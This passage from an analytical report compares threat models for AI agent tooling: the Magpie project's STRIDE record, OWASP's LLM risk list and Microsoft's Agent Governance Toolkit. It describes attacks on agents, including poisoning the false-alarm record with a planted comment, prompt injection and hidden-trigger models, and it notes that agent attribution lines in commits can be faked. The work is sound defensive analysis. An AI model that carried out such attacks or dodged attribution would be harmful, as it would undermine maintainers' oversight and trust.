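The backtest also gives little evidence about whether the record saves time. Nearly all the items were real problems, so it didn't measure how many bad reports the procedure would correctly close, and a threat model that sent every report to a human would have passed.

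An attacker could also try to change the record itself. In row F.3, a reporter whose finding the project rejected plants a comment saying that the team agreed the behaviour was by design. If a skill copies that comment into the list of known false alarms, the first check will close every similar report. The countermeasures require each false alarm to cite an existing claim in the model. They also rerun past fixes against every proposed change to the model, and if a change would close one of them, its author may only narrow the change. But the record cites skill files for these rules, so a person should review changes to disclaimers as carefully as changes to the gateway.

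### How the record keeps up with the code

The record's header lists the commit it describes, `7d31a723d`, on development version 0.9.0. The latest release is 0.1.0, so anyone who installs it gets older code than the record describes. Marketplace installations follow the main branch and are closer to the described commit.

The maintainers list the events that force a revision:

- Magpie adds a skill family, tool adapter, enforcement component or way of installing.
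- A component changes what it runs outside the sandbox or what it trusts.
- Somebody changes the shipped agent settings or the register of approved models.
- A report fits no category, or somebody closed one on the strength of an unconfirmed claim.
- A red-team exercise or an audit before a release takes place.

Anyone who proposes a new skill that drafts code changes must add a STRIDE row in the same merge request, or the skill fails review.

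Appendix A shows where each section of the May version is now, and the old text keeps its headings, so links from old tickets still work. The mapping is incomplete for the 11 residual risks, where it points to only five disclaimers, so a reader has to go to Appendix B to learn, for example, that a public fix can reveal the flaw.

In a commit message, a `Generated-by:` line names the agent and a `Signed-off-by:` line names the human reviewer. Magpie forbids `Co-Authored-By:` for agents so that nobody mistakes one for a human author. A commit in another Apache Software Foundation project, *Add in-repo threat model and point AGENTS.md/SECURITY.md at it*, has the line `Generated-by: Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.8)`, and its message describes the threat model as a draft for the project's committee to review. These lines are plain text that anyone making the commit can leave out or falsify. Signed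 commits would be better evidence, but Magpie leaves signing to each project.

Even this record has become inconsistent. Appendix B mentions fifteen security skills but lists fourteen. Row D.5 refers to a residual risk that isn't on the list. The record commits the project to a red-team exercise every quarter, but according to residual risk 5, nobody has scheduled one. A short script could catch the first two errors.

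### What the OWASP list would have added

Magpie's maintainers used STRIDE and did not map their boundaries to OWASP's list. The mapping looks like this:

| OWASP entry (2026) | Where the record covers it | What the OWASP question would add |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt injection | B1 and B9 | Little |
| LLM02 Sensitive information disclosure | B2 to B5, and B9 | Little |
| LLM03 Excessive agency | B2 and B6 | Little |
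| LLM04 Supply chain | B5 and B7 | Little |
| LLM05 Data and model poisoning | B1, for text that stays in the tracker | A hosted model with a hidden trigger |
| LLM06 Unbounded consumption | B1 and B5, as a flood of mail | A limit on what a task may spend |
| LLM07 Misinformation | B3 and B4, for mistakes that leak secrets | A wrong verdict with no attacker involved |
| LLM08 Hidden context exposure | B1, for prompts and credentials in a reply | Whether a reply could reveal a project's private settings |
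| LLM09 Vector and embedding weaknesses | Nowhere, since Magpie lists no search by meaning | A written reason for the empty row |
| LLM10 Improper output handling | B6, where outside text reaches commands only through files | Little |

The gap under misinformation is the most serious. No STRIDE row covers the agent wrongly judging a genuine report invalid when no hostile text is involved. The maintainer's confirmation might catch the mistake, but a tired volunteer could well agree with a fluent explanation and leave the flaw unfixed. The team could measure this risk by running old, confirmed reports through the skill and counting how many it rejects.

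Under data and model poisoning, the record excludes the threat of a malicious model provider. The record must be revised when the register of approved models changes, but a provider can update a model without any change to the register. Under unbounded consumption, the maintainers rely on the list's moderators to handle floods of mail and accept that the agent will process whatever gets through.

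A team that used only the OWASP list would have missed other things. Five STRIDE rows cover repudiation, such as an insider who closes a report and later blames the agent. Those rows led to the agent's separate identity in the tracker and the lines in commit messages. None of OWASP's ten entries covers how to establish who did something. The list also doesn't cover when a secret stops being secret, which is B4's entire purpose.

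### Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft's record starts from the product's parts. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) announced the toolkit in April as open-source software for controlling agents while they run. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* also uses STRIDE at the main trust boundaries and covers four layers:

- Agent OS enforces policies and handles approvals.
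- AgentMesh handles identity, delegated trust and messages between agents.
- Agent Runtime sets sandbox limits and has a kill switch.
- Agent SRE detects cascading failures and stops them with circuit breakers.

These layers cover several agentic risks that the LLM list handles poorly, including insecure messages between agents (ASI07) and cascading failures (ASI08). Microsoft maps its threat model to all ten agentic entries in a separate document. An auditor can look up OWASP codes there, but for Magpie would have to build a table like the one above. Because the mapping is in its own file, a developer can change the threat model and forget to update the mapping.

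Magpie's record is better suited to deciding whether a reported flaw counts as a vulnerability. It is also unusually frank about weaknesses, and attackers can read it too. Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025) argue in *Publish Your Threat Models!* that the benefits of publication far outweigh the dangers, though they recommend reviewing and redacting internal threat models first. Publication is less risky for Magpie than it would be for the mail assistant's company, since attackers can already study Magpie's code.

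Each record describes a component that other people will build into a larger system. The Apache Software Foundation advises that whoever deploys such software should ideally write a threat model for the entire system, using the component's model as an input. If the mail assistant's company used Microsoft's toolkit as its gateway, its team would still have to write down who may read each contract. If it used Magpie, the team would also take on eight duties that the maintainers assign to users, including reading every proposed change before approving it.
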